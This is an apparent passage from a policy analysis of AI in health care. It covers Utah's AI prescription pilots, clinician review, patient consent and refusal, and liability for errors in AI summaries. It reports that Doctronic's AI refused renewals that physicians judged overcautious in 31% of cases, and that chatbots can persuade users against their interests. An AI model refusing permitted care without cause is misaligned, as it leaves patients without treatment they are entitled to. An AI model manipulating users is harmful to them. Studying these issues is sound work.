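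The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes a system that renews prescriptions. Patients prove their identity and photograph their pill bottles. The system checks the prescription against a national database and asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illness and blood tests. It may renew the same drug at the same dose for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it must pass the request to a physician if the information conflicts or the case is complicated. It cannot start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

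Under the agreement, human review shrinks in stages. Physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it is sent to the pharmacy, every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has been sent, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state later made the first stage stricter by requiring each group of medicines to reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This was a sensible correction, since 250 prescriptions spread over some 190 drugs would average little more than one per drug. The state also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

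Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that after seven months the pilot was still in its first stage, with a physician checking every renewal. The system was therefore not yet autonomous, although some commentators had described it that way. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of cases.

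Of every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first physician held up about nine, and the second thought about six of those nine could have gone ahead. This resembles the w in the calculation above, where a reviewer interferes with outputs that were already acceptable. But a request for more information is mild interference, and the second physician was not necessarily right. If the drug would have been dangerous for even one of the nine patients, the other eight delays may have been worth it.

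The figures also have a weakness that adding more patients would not fix. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each renewal using the information the AI had collected in a short interview. If a patient forgot to mention kidney disease, the AI and the physician could agree and both be wrong. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. An independent check with the full record would be a much better test than agreement between the AI and Doctronic's physicians.

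The AI was more cautious than the physicians about the remaining 28% of requests. The physicians thought that 31% of its refusals were overcautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more requests. This might help patients who were refused without good reason, but the physicians had been checking the system before this change, so the company would need new figures for the tuned version.

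About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Because physicians were authorising every prescription, the safety record reflected the work of both the AI and the physicians. Outside testers had also found ways to deliberately misuse the system, though the Office thought its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

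### From renewals to first prescriptions

*AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (HealthDay, 2026) reports that Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering AI-written acne prescriptions in Utah in October 2026. The AI system writes each prescription after analysing the patient's medical history and a scan of their face. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are sent. For the next 400 patients, a physician reviews the prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them. After that, the checks cover at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

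The system may choose among only eight creams and gels, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy excludes people who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne. Physician review can be reduced only after the AI's decisions have agreed with physicians' in at least 95% of cases and it has missed none of the conditions that should stop it. A severe adverse event returns the whole system to full physician review.

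The Office tests more cautiously where a wrong answer would do more harm and the harm would be harder to undo. By that standard, acne cream is an easier case than some renewals, even though diagnosing a patient sounds like a larger step than renewing her prescription. The creams' likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Doctronic's list includes apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. A patient could bleed dangerously if she took one when she should not, or have a stroke if she ran out.

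Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes two similar pilots. August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults, and Expect Fitness will draft pelvic-floor exercise plans that physical therapists review in the first stage. All these programmes would eventually break the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule, although their early stages comply with it or come close.

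### The case for handing over a task

Supporters of replacement can argue that when an AI is rarely wrong at a narrow task, a clinician who reviews its work may add more errors than she removes, and could use her time for something else. Doctronic argues in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. If so, a system that asks every patient about side effects and new medicines may be more thorough than the physician it replaces. The fair comparison is with what busy doctors actually do, which can fall far short of good practice.

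The argument becomes much stronger where clinicians are scarce. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, according to the same agreement. Dan Liljenquist of Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035, KPCW reported in *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). If a reviewed service can see only 700 of the 1,000 people who need it, cutting errors from 80 to 60 per 1,000 cases does not help the 300 it turns away. Many of the tuberculosis programmes that use software to read chest X-rays are in this position.

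Whether clinicians are scarce depends on the place, though, and a company can overstate the scarcity. Doctronic also sells $39 video visits with licensed physicians, more than 100 of them in Utah. A patient who can afford a visit could talk briefly with a doctor instead of using an AI renewal. AI might still be cheaper and quicker for her, but convenience should not justify the same risks as a lack of any other care.

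### The case for keeping a clinician

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. It argued that even a seemingly routine renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, notice a side effect or realise that the drug no longer works, and that patients who keep renewing without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This addressed the immediate safety concern, but not the Board's objection to the later stages of the pilot.

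The Board's argument is good for patients whose doctors reassess them at renewal, but weaker for the rest. The Board did not say how many doctors use renewals to reassess patients. An AI that may only renew or refuse could correctly refuse tablets to the dizzy patient in the earlier example, but it could not decide that she needs a different dose and a blood pressure check that afternoon. A physician would have to take over her case quickly, or the refusal would leave her worse off.

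Rare errors are another reason for caution, because a fault in one system can affect every patient who uses it, possibly on the same day after an update, whereas a careless doctor can harm only her own patients. A reviewer who misses most ordinary mistakes may still notice when the software suddenly starts approving something absurd. The 60% and 3% in the calculation are averages over ordinary days, so they would not reflect the value of catching such a failure.

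Reviewing AI output also helps clinicians keep the skills they would need to take the task back, but not if they only glance at each output. A glance is also a poor safeguard, so clinicians who are kept in the process need time to examine the patient or the evidence. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, takes a firmer position. He told the Los Angeles Times, as HealthDay reported, that AI tools practising medicine on their own should have to meet very high standards, and that he doubted they could.

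### Evidence for moving a task

The most direct way to test AI against Whyte's standard would be a trial that randomly assigns patients with the same kind of request to a clinician, to AI with review, or to AI alone. Independent assessors with access to the full record would then judge the decisions by how much harm they could do. If AI alone did at least as well as AI with review, and patients fared no worse in the following months, there would be a good case for removing the review. Where there are no clinicians, AI would have to do better than the care people now receive, which may be none.

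Agreement with physicians is a reasonable early check, but it cannot replace such a trial. A system that agrees with physicians 95% of the time might be better or worse than they are in the other 5% of cases. Doctronic's proposal cites a study in which its AI and clinicians reached the same main diagnosis in 81% of 500 urgent-care visits, but this agreement rate does not establish which of them was right more often.

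The number of cases matters most for serious errors. If a system makes no serious error in 250 independent cases, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2% (statisticians divide three by the number of cases to get this upper limit). The limit falls to about 0.24% after 1,250 such cases, and a programme needs about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. Nolla's first 100 patients were too few to rule out a serious error rate of 3%, which is tolerable for acne cream but would not be for blood thinners.

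Some tasks should stay with clinicians even if a trial shows that the AI is accurate, because the right decision depends on what the patient wants or on an examination that the AI cannot perform. Other tasks may be handed to AI and later have to be returned to clinicians. A new version of the model, an addition to the list of drugs or a different group of patients can raise the error rate, so the evidence for autonomy applies only to the system and patients that researchers tested.

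Utah's design makes this evidence inexpensive to collect. When a group of medicines qualifies for the second stage, the state could have physicians check a random half of the renewals before they go to the pharmacy and the other half afterwards. Comparing the two halves would show how many harmful renewals the earlier check prevented, how many good ones it delayed and how much of the physicians' time it took.

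## What patients may know, consent to and refuse

WHO's autonomy principle protects patients as well as clinicians. WHO wants people to understand the part AI plays in their care, and wants the privacy of their data protected through valid informed consent. A patient might agree to have software read her scan but object to the hospital sending the scan to the company that makes the software.

In *Informed consent during clinical care*, a case study in its 2021 guidance, WHO asks physicians to try to explain why they are using AI, how it works and whether its outputs are explainable. It also asks them to describe what data the AI collects, who receives the data, and any weaknesses such as bias.

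In its guidance on large multi-modal models, WHO warns that once AI is part of ordinary practice, even a well-informed patient who is uncomfortable with it may be unable to withhold consent. Care without AI may be hard to find, or clinicians may have come to rely on it so much that they cannot treat the patient without it. Respondents in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, had the same worry. One asked whether patients could still refuse if AI reporting of scans became normal and people lost the skill to report them.

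According to a summary by the law firm Nixon Peabody, *The WHO's principled ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021), the 2021 guidance links data protection to a person's ability to opt out of automated processes. But *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists.

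### The World Medical Association's answers

The World Medical Association says that patients should learn about AI's role in their care "where possible", in terms they can understand. They should also be told about AI's limitations and potential for error, and how physician oversight helps to protect them. They should keep the right, "where feasible", to refuse AI-mediated interventions and ask for a human-only assessment. They may also ask for their data to be removed from AI systems, if this is feasible and legal.

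The WMA does not say who decides what is feasible, or whether cost counts. This matters because a hospital can make human-only assessment infeasible by its own choices, for example by not replacing radiologists who retire.

Patients also have the right, without that qualification, to challenge an AI recommendation they believe is wrong and to seek redress, including when an insurer uses AI to decide on coverage. This right is easier for a hospital to honour, because it requires extra work only when somebody objects. But patients can dispute only the errors they notice. A woman can point out that the software lists her as a smoker when she has never smoked, but she is unlikely to know that it missed a nodule in her lung.

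### A patient who refuses AI analysis of her scan

Suppose a woman comes to a hospital for a chest scan and says she doesn't want AI to analyse it. The hospital uses AI on every scan to triage it, mark suspicious areas and draft a report, which a radiologist edits and signs.

A patient can refuse a scan altogether, but may not be able to have the scan and refuse the AI analysis. *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, a UK analysis, notes that patients may refuse treatment for any reason, including distrust of AI, but that it is unclear whether this right covers AI analysis of their tissue samples. Professionals have traditionally decided how to process samples, and a hospital could argue that the same applies to scans.

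Under WHO's principle, the hospital should tell her what the software does. WHO's passage on consent describes her predicament but does not specify what the hospital must offer her, so staff would have to infer it from the principle. A reasonable interpretation is that they should try to read her scan without the software and, if they cannot, tell her whether another hospital could.

Under the WMA's statement, whether a patient can refuse to have AI read her scan depends on feasibility. If a radiologist can open the images with the software turned off, the hospital should offer the patient that option, even if she has to wait longer. Otherwise, she is still entitled to an explanation, a physician's review of the AI output and the chance to dispute it. The WMA also says that when patients cannot refuse, their data must "remain anonymous and non-traceable". This safeguard is hard to apply to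 her scan, because a result that nobody can trace to her is useless for treating her. The hospital could remove her name before the software's supplier sees the images and add it back afterwards, but the scan would still be traceable within the hospital. Removing her name also wouldn't help if she objected because she wanted a person to judge her scan.

It therefore makes sense to start by asking what she is worried about, as Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*. If she is worried about privacy, the hospital may be able to process the scan on its own computers. If she is afraid that no one will really look at the scan, the radiologist could read the images before seeing the software's marks. If she belongs to a group that was scarce in the data used to develop or test the software, Temsah and colleagues say, refusing may be a rational response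 to uncertainty, and the hospital should tell her what it knows about how well the software works for people like her.

They also distinguish a patient's claim to keep unwanted technology out of her care from her claim that the hospital should supply staff and time for an alternative. They consider the second claim weaker, and do not think a hospital must maintain a complete non-AI service for patients who refuse AI. That seems right for a small hospital that never had enough radiologists. It is less convincing for one whose radiologists read every scan without AI until last year, since a patient who refused would only be asking for the service it used to provide.

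She should also know that refusing AI may leave her worse off. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists found more cancers with AI than without it. That result is for mammograms, so the hospital would need evidence about chest scans before telling her that refusing would leave her worse off.

### Is "consent for governance" consent?

The WMA says informed consent may extend to "consent for governance" when it is impractical for patients to fully understand the technology. Under this form of consent, patients place justified trust in physicians, institutions and regulators to protect their rights and safety.

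That condition is so easy to meet that the fallback could become the normal case. Hardly any patient understands how an MRI scanner forms an image, and ordinary consent has never required it. What she needs is the information that would matter to her decision, such as the risks, the benefits and the alternatives. She can have this for AI too. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, lists what a hospital should disclose:

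- that it is using an AI tool
- what the tool does
- roughly how it works, including the clinician's role
- why the hospital believes it improves care
- how the hospital monitors its performance, including in subgroups of patients
- what choice the patient has about it, if any

Some patients prefer to rely on institutions. In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, a study of AI in medication reviews, some participants saw no need for their doctor to mention an AI tool because they were confident that the UK's National Health Service (NHS) would have tested it. *The social licence for research*, a paper about a troubled English scheme to reuse data from medical records, reports that people who agree to take part in research often care less about the details of the consent form than about whether they trust the enterprise. A patient can exercise autonomy by leaving a judgement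 to someone else, provided she knows what she is leaving to them and could have said no.

The WMA's description of consent for governance includes neither condition. It requires the trust to be justified, which depends on how well institutions do their work, not on anything the patient has agreed to. Elsewhere, the statement gives her a right to refuse, but only where feasible. If the hospital in the example neither asks her nor lets her refuse, she hasn't consented to anything, even if its governance is excellent.

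Patients may not always trust health systems, and their trust may not always be justified. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites a survey in which only a third of US adults trusted health systems to use AI responsibly. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* reports that only 8% of health-care organisations in another 2025 survey were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks. People with little trust are also the most likely to want to be asked for consent. In *Trust and digital privacy in healthcare*, a Swedish survey, 24% of people with low trust in health care would let researchers use their records without consent, compared with 38% of those with high trust.

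*Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* (Spector-Bagdady and London, 2025) offers a better way to decide when to rely on patient consent. (London was a member of WHO's expert group.) It contrasts a mental health chatbot that a patient may use before booking a therapy appointment with software that monitors hospital records for signs of sepsis, which neither patients nor clinicians can usually opt out of. Consent suits the chatbot because the patient can choose whether to use it. The sepsis software has to be justified by evidence that it is safe, effective and fair, and a patient's consent cannot make up for weak evidence. On this view, the WMA is right to ask for trustworthy institutions but wrong to call the result consent.

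The label could also do harm. Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, argues against a duty to disclose, partly because it may give institutions a way to avoid accountability when they use these systems badly. After an error, a hospital could defend itself with a form in which the patient accepted its AI governance. That risk is a poor reason to keep patients uninformed, though it is a good reason to stop hospitals from using disclosure as a defence.

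### What patients want to be told

In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, McGhee, Barrett and colleagues (2025) surveyed 226 people about to have a CT or MRI scan at one US centre. About 90% thought they should be told if AI was used on their images, and 91% thought patients should have the right to opt out even if doctors believed the AI was helpful. Two-thirds would not accept a screening scan read only by AI.

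These figures do not show that 91% would opt out. In the same survey, 71% wanted AI applied to their images if there was strong evidence that it improved care, and 86% wanted it if it could find disease that would otherwise be missed. Respondents could also support a right to refuse without giving anything up. McGhee and colleagues did not ask how many would still refuse if it meant waiting another two weeks for a result, which is closer to the choice a hospital would have to offer. They also did not record how many people declined to take part.

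*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a much larger survey of 13,806 patients in 43 countries, found that 57.6% had a generally positive view of AI in health care and 71.4% preferred facilities that use it. US adults seem warier. Stanford Health Policy reports that 60% would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and 63% said it was very true that they would want to be notified.

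In interviews and focus groups, people disagree about how much they need to know. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to be told, so that he would know AI had influenced the physician's opinion. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, many participants wanted to hear about AI before anyone used it, and thought informed consent was particularly important when the stakes were high.

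Physicians worry about overloading patients with information. A bioinformatician in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* asked whether surgeons should have to get permission to use a particular type of suture. Comparing AI to a suture works for software that sharpens an image, but less well for software that suggests a diagnosis, because a patient may well give the diagnosis less weight if she knows it came from software.

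US law generally supports the physicians' position. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), the legal scholar Sara Gerke says that the current doctrine of informed consent does not necessarily require doctors to disclose their use of AI in most cases. The doctrine covers information that is material to a reasonable patient's decision to accept care. Survey answers could help show that the use of AI is material, but patients may want to know about it even if it would not change their decision.

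*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a disclosure that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The patient hears one sentence saying that AI will assist but a human remains responsible, gets a short plain-language label with the system's limitations, and can choose human-only review without penalty. For a doctor who sees 25 patients a day, this would add 25 to 38 minutes to each day, so a clinic would probably have to reserve it for some tools.

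Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu have proposed a framework for deciding when hospitals should notify patients about the use of AI or ask for their consent. According to *Consent All the Way Down*, the decision depends on the risk of physical harm and on how much the patient could act on the information, such as by opting out or checking the output more carefully. The hospital should ask for consent if both are high and notify the patient if only one is, but it need do neither if both are low. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* adds that Mello and colleagues still want hospitals to be open about their use of AI in general and to involve patients in governing it.

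This is a workable way to spare patients a list of thirty tools, but *Consent All the Way Down* identifies a weakness in it. The hospital is supposed to estimate the risk that remains after a clinician has checked the output. If it assumes, without measuring, that clinicians catch most errors, many tools will seem too safe to mention.

### Disclosure and trust

Telling patients about AI can make them think less of the care they receive. Mello and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that patients find AI-drafted messages more empathetic than those written by physicians, but rate the same messages significantly lower once they know about the AI. Disclosure is harmful if it leads a patient to ignore good advice, but it could be useful if it leads her to question bad advice.

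Laypeople seem poor at telling inaccurate AI medical advice from a doctor's. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showed people answers to medical questions without saying who had written them. Some came from doctors on an online health platform, some were AI answers that doctors had judged accurate, and others were AI answers with errors or inappropriate recommendations. The 300 participants rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers and said they would follow them at similar or higher rates, according to Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025).

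The participants were judging text about somebody else's problem, and might be more careful with their own. Still, if they cannot tell good advice from bad, an AI label will probably make them trust both less. A label would help more if it listed what the patient should check. The dizzy patient in the earlier example can't assess advice about blood pressure drugs, but she can check that the reply names the right tablets and dose.

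### California's rule for AI-written messages

California's AB 3030, in force since 1 January 2025, regulates the use of generative AI to produce messages to patients about clinical information. Unless a clinician has checked the message, it must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a person. The rule covers "a health facility, clinic, physician's office, or office of a group practice" (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024) and applies to both written and spoken messages.

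A message needs neither the disclaimer nor the instructions if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed it, according to the text quoted by Future of Privacy Forum (2024). The Medical Board of California (2024), which supported the bill, listed this exemption among recent amendments, along with the limit to clinical information. Physicians who break the rule answer to the state's medical boards, according to CalMatters.

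If the clinic's software sends the dizzy patient a reply that nobody has read, California requires the clinic to tell her that AI wrote it and how to contact a person. The clinic does not have to tell her anything if her doctor reads the draft before sending it, even if the doctor changes nothing. A nurse's review would also be enough, so California is less strict than the WMA about who must review the reply.

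The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have someone read each message, and it spares patients a warning on messages that a clinician has properly corrected. But review does not remove the risk. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, most physicians failed to deal with any given planted error, and a real message with such an error could reach a patient in California with no sign that AI was involved. A clinic that expects patients to dislike the disclaimer also has an incentive to review messages quickly rather than well. California could require reviewed messages to carry a line such as "drafted by AI and checked by Dr Lee". This would tell the patient that AI was involved and who is responsible, though it might also lower her opinion of the message.

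AB 3030 gives patients information but no right to refuse AI. It would also do little for the woman with the chest scan, because it covers the hospital's written messages to her, not its reading of the image.

### When patients ask a chatbot directly

All of these rights depend on a clinic that can inform the patient or receive her refusal. A person who types her symptoms into a chatbot at home has chosen to use AI, but nobody has explained its error rate to her, and no clinician will see the answer. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice, according to *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in eClinicalMedicine. That figure probably includes requests for recipes and exercise plans as well as questions about symptoms. The editorial concludes that such tools often give misleading or dangerous information, even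 though AI models can pass medical examinations.

Besides wrong answers, WHO is concerned that chatbots may become more persuasive and more addictive, and may talk people into acting against their own interests. It cites a person in Belgium with anxiety who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot, although one case cannot establish how much the chatbot contributed. Companies may keep what users tell their chatbots and use it to improve their models, and one chatbot mistakenly disclosed other people's chat histories. WHO is also concerned that a chatbot may not identify a patient's problem if her experience of illness is missing from the model's training data, and that she may therefore never reach appropriate care.

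Regulators have trouble classifying these products. A clinical application faces closer scrutiny than a "wellness" application, and WHO says that chatbots arguably fall into a grey zone between the two. A company can offer a general chatbot without calling it a health product, and people will still ask it about their health. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *World first safety guide for public use of AI health chatbots* describes the result as a governance vacuum, in which users have to separate sound advice from invented advice by themselves. The project team is writing a guide to help them. A guide is worth having, but the MIT results suggest that many people will struggle to tell sound advice from invented advice even when they try.

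In mental health, an AI product's label is a poor guide to how people use it. In March 2026, WHO drew attention to people, especially the young, seeking emotional support from generative AI tools that were not designed or tested for mental health. Its recommendations followed a workshop of more than 30 experts and apply to general-purpose AI as well as mental health products, according to EMJ's *Experts Flag AI as Public Mental Health Concern*. WHO wants impact assessments to examine long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence, which a test of factual accuracy would miss. The UK medicines regulator took a more modest step, publishing five things to check before using a digital mental health tool, as HTN's *WHO issues three recommendations for responsible AI use in mental health* (2026) reports.

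Clinicians can still catch some bad advice afterwards if they know about it. *Generative AI use before medical visits*, a social media survey in Poland, found that 428 of the 519 people who had used AI before a medical visit said they had not told a physician. The researchers warn that this is not a true rate of concealment, because they did not confirm that everyone went on to see a doctor. Of all respondents, 72% thought physicians should ask about AI use. If the dizzy patient stopped her tablets on a chatbot's advice three days before she wrote to her doctor, the doctor may find out only by asking.

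## Who answers for an error

A person who follows bad advice from a chatbot at home may have nobody to claim against. WHO warns that, in the United States, professional liability rules do not cover AI systems themselves and exceptions in product and consumer law may defeat the person's claim. For a hospital patient, the problem is that several parties may have contributed to the mistake and each can blame another.

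In a hypothetical case, a man arrives at a hospital with pneumonia, feverish and confused. His 400-page record includes a one-page letter from eight years ago reporting that penicillin caused a life-threatening reaction. Nobody copied this into the allergy field, so the pharmacy's software will not flag a prescription for penicillin. An LMM summarises the record and omits the allergy. A doctor reads the summary, signs it and prescribes a penicillin. The man survives the reaction, but with brain damage.

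### What each party knew and could have done

The developer, which built the general model, knew that such models leave things out when they summarise long documents. It could have measured and published how often this happens, but it had no way of knowing where this hospital's staff record allergies.

The provider, which turned the model into a summary tool, was better placed to catch missed allergies. It could have run the tool on records with known allergies and counted the omissions. If it had found that the tool missed one allergy in 200, it could have added an ordinary text search for words such as "allergic" and "reaction" and shown the results beside the summary.

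The hospital could easily have found out that some of its patients' allergies are recorded only in old letters. If it admits 2,000 patients with a drug allergy each year, it can expect about ten omissions, based on the provider's figure. The hospital also decided how many patients the doctor had to see that morning.

The doctor had the last good chance to protect the man. His daughter was in the waiting room and would have mentioned his penicillin allergy if anyone had asked. But a doctor who treats 100 patients with allergies a year would see a summary that omits an allergy about once every two years, and it would look exactly like the summary of a patient with no allergies.

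*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a 2026 review, sorts responsibility by what went wrong. Professional negligence may predominate if a clinician follows an obviously implausible output without adequate review. The maker's or provider's responsibility matters more if the system fails despite appropriate use, and the hospital's if it neglected validation, training, staffing or monitoring. These categories overlap, according to the review. In the allergy case, nothing in the summary was implausible, and whether the tool "failed" depends on whether its specification discloses one omission in 200. If the hospital never tested the tool on its own records, its fault is the clearest.

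Hospitals could settle some of this in advance. *Accountability for large language models in health care* proposes a charter for allocating responsibility, and notes that the EU's AI Act does not require a health system to identify, before deployment, who is responsible for each foreseeable failure. Here the hospital and the provider could have listed "summary omits a drug allergy" and named the party that had to test for it. Such a contract is useful between companies, but it cannot cancel the legal duties either owes the patient.

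Without such an agreement, it can be unclear who is responsible for errors even after they have been counted. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* mentions a study of AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Radiologists were responsible for the diagnosis, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases.

### How WHO divides responsibility

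WHO expects the parties to blame one another. A developer may demand that providers and deployers bear the liability, and they may reply that the developer's choice of training data caused the harm. Developers and providers may also argue that a regulator's approval should free them from all liability.

WHO holds that developers should not escape responsibility, and that deployers should answer for harm if they ignored clear warnings. It suggests that governments could hold developers or providers responsible for false content that neither of them corrected or avoided after release. Deployers should not use a large multimodal model in a setting where they know avoidable errors or biases make it unsuitable. They should also communicate the risks they ought to know about, and not in fine print. In some circumstances, a deployer may have to suspend a tool even if no law requires the suspension.

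Who is to blame depends largely on what counts as a clear warning. If the provider told the hospital that its tool misses allergies in scanned letters, and the hospital switched it on anyway, most of the blame should move to the hospital. But nearly every LMM comes with a general notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check its output. If that were enough, a developer could hand over all its responsibility just by including the notice. A warning is useful only if it is specific enough for the hospital to act on, for example by giving the kind of record affected and the rate of omissions.

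WHO's 2021 guidance suggested a "faultless" model that holds everyone involved in developing and deploying an AI system responsible, whatever their intentions or ability to control the outcome. The aim was to prevent a shared problem from leaving no one responsible. The 2024 guidance instead assigns duties stage by stage, which is fairer to a doctor or a small clinic but gives each party more room to argue that the failure occurred at another stage.

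### Three ways to compensate the patient

Liability rules exist partly to let injured people obtain compensation. Comité de Bioética de España's *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), a joint opinion of the Portuguese, Spanish and Italian ethics committees, describes liability as legal with an ethical foundation, because it guarantees the protection of the people involved, above all the most vulnerable. WHO discusses three mechanisms that would help such people when ordinary claims fail.

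In an ordinary negligence claim, the man would have to prove that someone breached a duty and that the breach caused his injury. He might need to explain why a model dropped one line from 400 pages, which even its developer may not know. A *presumption of causality* would relieve him of part of this burden. Under the version WHO describes, he must show that a party failed to meet an obligation relevant to the harm and that a causal link with the AI's performance is likely. The court can then presume that the failure caused the damage unless the party rebuts this, perhaps by identifying another cause.

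The presumption has the advantage of shifting the burden of proof to the companies and hospitals that hold the test results and logs, while still letting a careful party defend itself. Its drawback is that the man still has to identify a breached obligation. If the hospital tested the tool, trained its staff and met every other requirement, the presumption would not help him against it.

*Strict liability* removes that obstacle. WHO suggests that governments may wish to treat LMMs in health care as products for which developers, providers and deployers are liable regardless of fault. The man would have to show that the summary omitted the allergy and that the omission led to his injury, but not that anyone was careless. WHO recognises that this might discourage the use of more sophisticated models, but it also sees a benefit in that, because companies might be less willing to rush a product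 into hospitals before anyone understands its risks.

Tired doctors also miss allergies when they read long records themselves, and in most countries the patient then has to prove negligence. If a hospital had to pay for every error in an AI summary but only for careless errors in a human one, it might keep using human summaries even where they harmed more patients.

A *no-fault compensation fund* would pay the man without blaming anyone. Some countries already compensate vaccine injuries this way, and WHO thinks the approach may suit algorithms that evolve in ways no party can fully control. But if every company contributes the same amount to the fund, none of them gains by making its product safer. *Liability and Standard of Care in AI-Driven Psychiatric Practice*, a European viewpoint from 2026, therefore says a fund needs strong regulatory enforcement and the means to recover money from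 those at fault. Contributions that rose with past claims against each company would also help.

A fund that covered only injuries caused by AI would still have to decide whether AI caused each injury, and the provider could argue that the doctor would have missed the letter anyway. New Zealand avoids that dispute because its accident compensation scheme covers injuries from medical treatment generally, without requiring proof of fault.

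All three mechanisms can fail because the patient may not know that an LMM was involved, a problem WHO raises about lawsuits. The man's family can hardly claim for an omission in a summary they have never heard of. Patients therefore need to be told about the use of AI if they are to be compensated, as well as out of respect.

The strict-liability argument and the fund both come from the 2021 guidance, which recommended determining whether such funds were appropriate and how to pay for them. In 2024 WHO said that recommendation was still valid but did not design a fund. Its only formal recommendation on liability that year was that governments should make sure victims can claim compensation, however hard it is to assign blame. This is a good test for any system, but it leaves governments to decide how to meet it.

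### Does the physician always answer?

The World Medical Association (WMA) gives two answers in the same statement. It always leaves "final responsibility and accountability" with the physician, but its liability clause calls for clear lines of legal liability covering AI developers, physicians and health-care organisations, with accountability shared in proportion to each party's role "rather than defaulting to a single actor alone".

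One way to reconcile them is to separate answering for a decision from paying compensation for it. The doctor in the allergy case would always have to explain to the family what happened, and could face her professional body. The hospital and the provider could also contribute to the compensation. This arrangement is sensible and may be what the WMA meant, but the WMA's wording does not make the distinction. It uses "accountability" both for what always lies with the physician and for what everyone should share.

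The ambiguity could hurt physicians in court. A patient's lawyer can quote the WMA's rule that a physician must review all AI outputs, and argue that a doctor who signed a faulty summary fell below her profession's own standard. The WMA wrote the rule to protect physicians' authority, but the provider's lawyer could also quote it to shift the blame onto the doctor.

Dubai's health chief, Alawi Alsheikh-Ali, gave a similarly mixed answer in November 2026. According to Gulf News' *Dubai's health chief*, he said that the physician is responsible when AI assists, but that a defective product shifts some liability to its developer, and that a hospital may share responsibility if it let staff use AI without proper vetting, monitoring or training. He thought responsibility would "probably" be shared. That is a reasonable description of how a court might divide liability in the allergy case, but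 it gives the doctor little idea of her share.

#### The crumple zone

If the shares of responsibility stay vague, doctors may end up in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little control over. Elish gives the example of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut the flow of cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them.

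A tidy summary can mislead a doctor into thinking the software has found every allergy, when it shows only that the software has finished. If an allergy is missed, her signature is still the easiest thing for an investigator to find, even though she did not choose the tool, did not know how often it left out information and could not read the 400 pages it summarised before her next patient.

Defenders of undivided responsibility reply that it protects patients. A family can turn to one identifiable person, who cannot refer them to one supplier after another. A doctor who expects to share the blame with a software company may also check less carefully. In this case the doctor could have asked the daughter one question, and a rule that completely excused the doctor would remove a reason to ask it.

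That reply justifies holding her accountable for what she could reasonably have done, but not holding her solely accountable. The threat of liability can deter only errors that people can avoid, and in the trial in Pakistan even doctors trained to evaluate AI critically did badly when its advice was wrong. Sole responsibility also conflicts with the WMA's wish that physicians report AI incidents. If reporting the missing allergy means admitting fault, the doctor has a reason to keep quiet, and the hospital may not learn of the other nine omissions that year.

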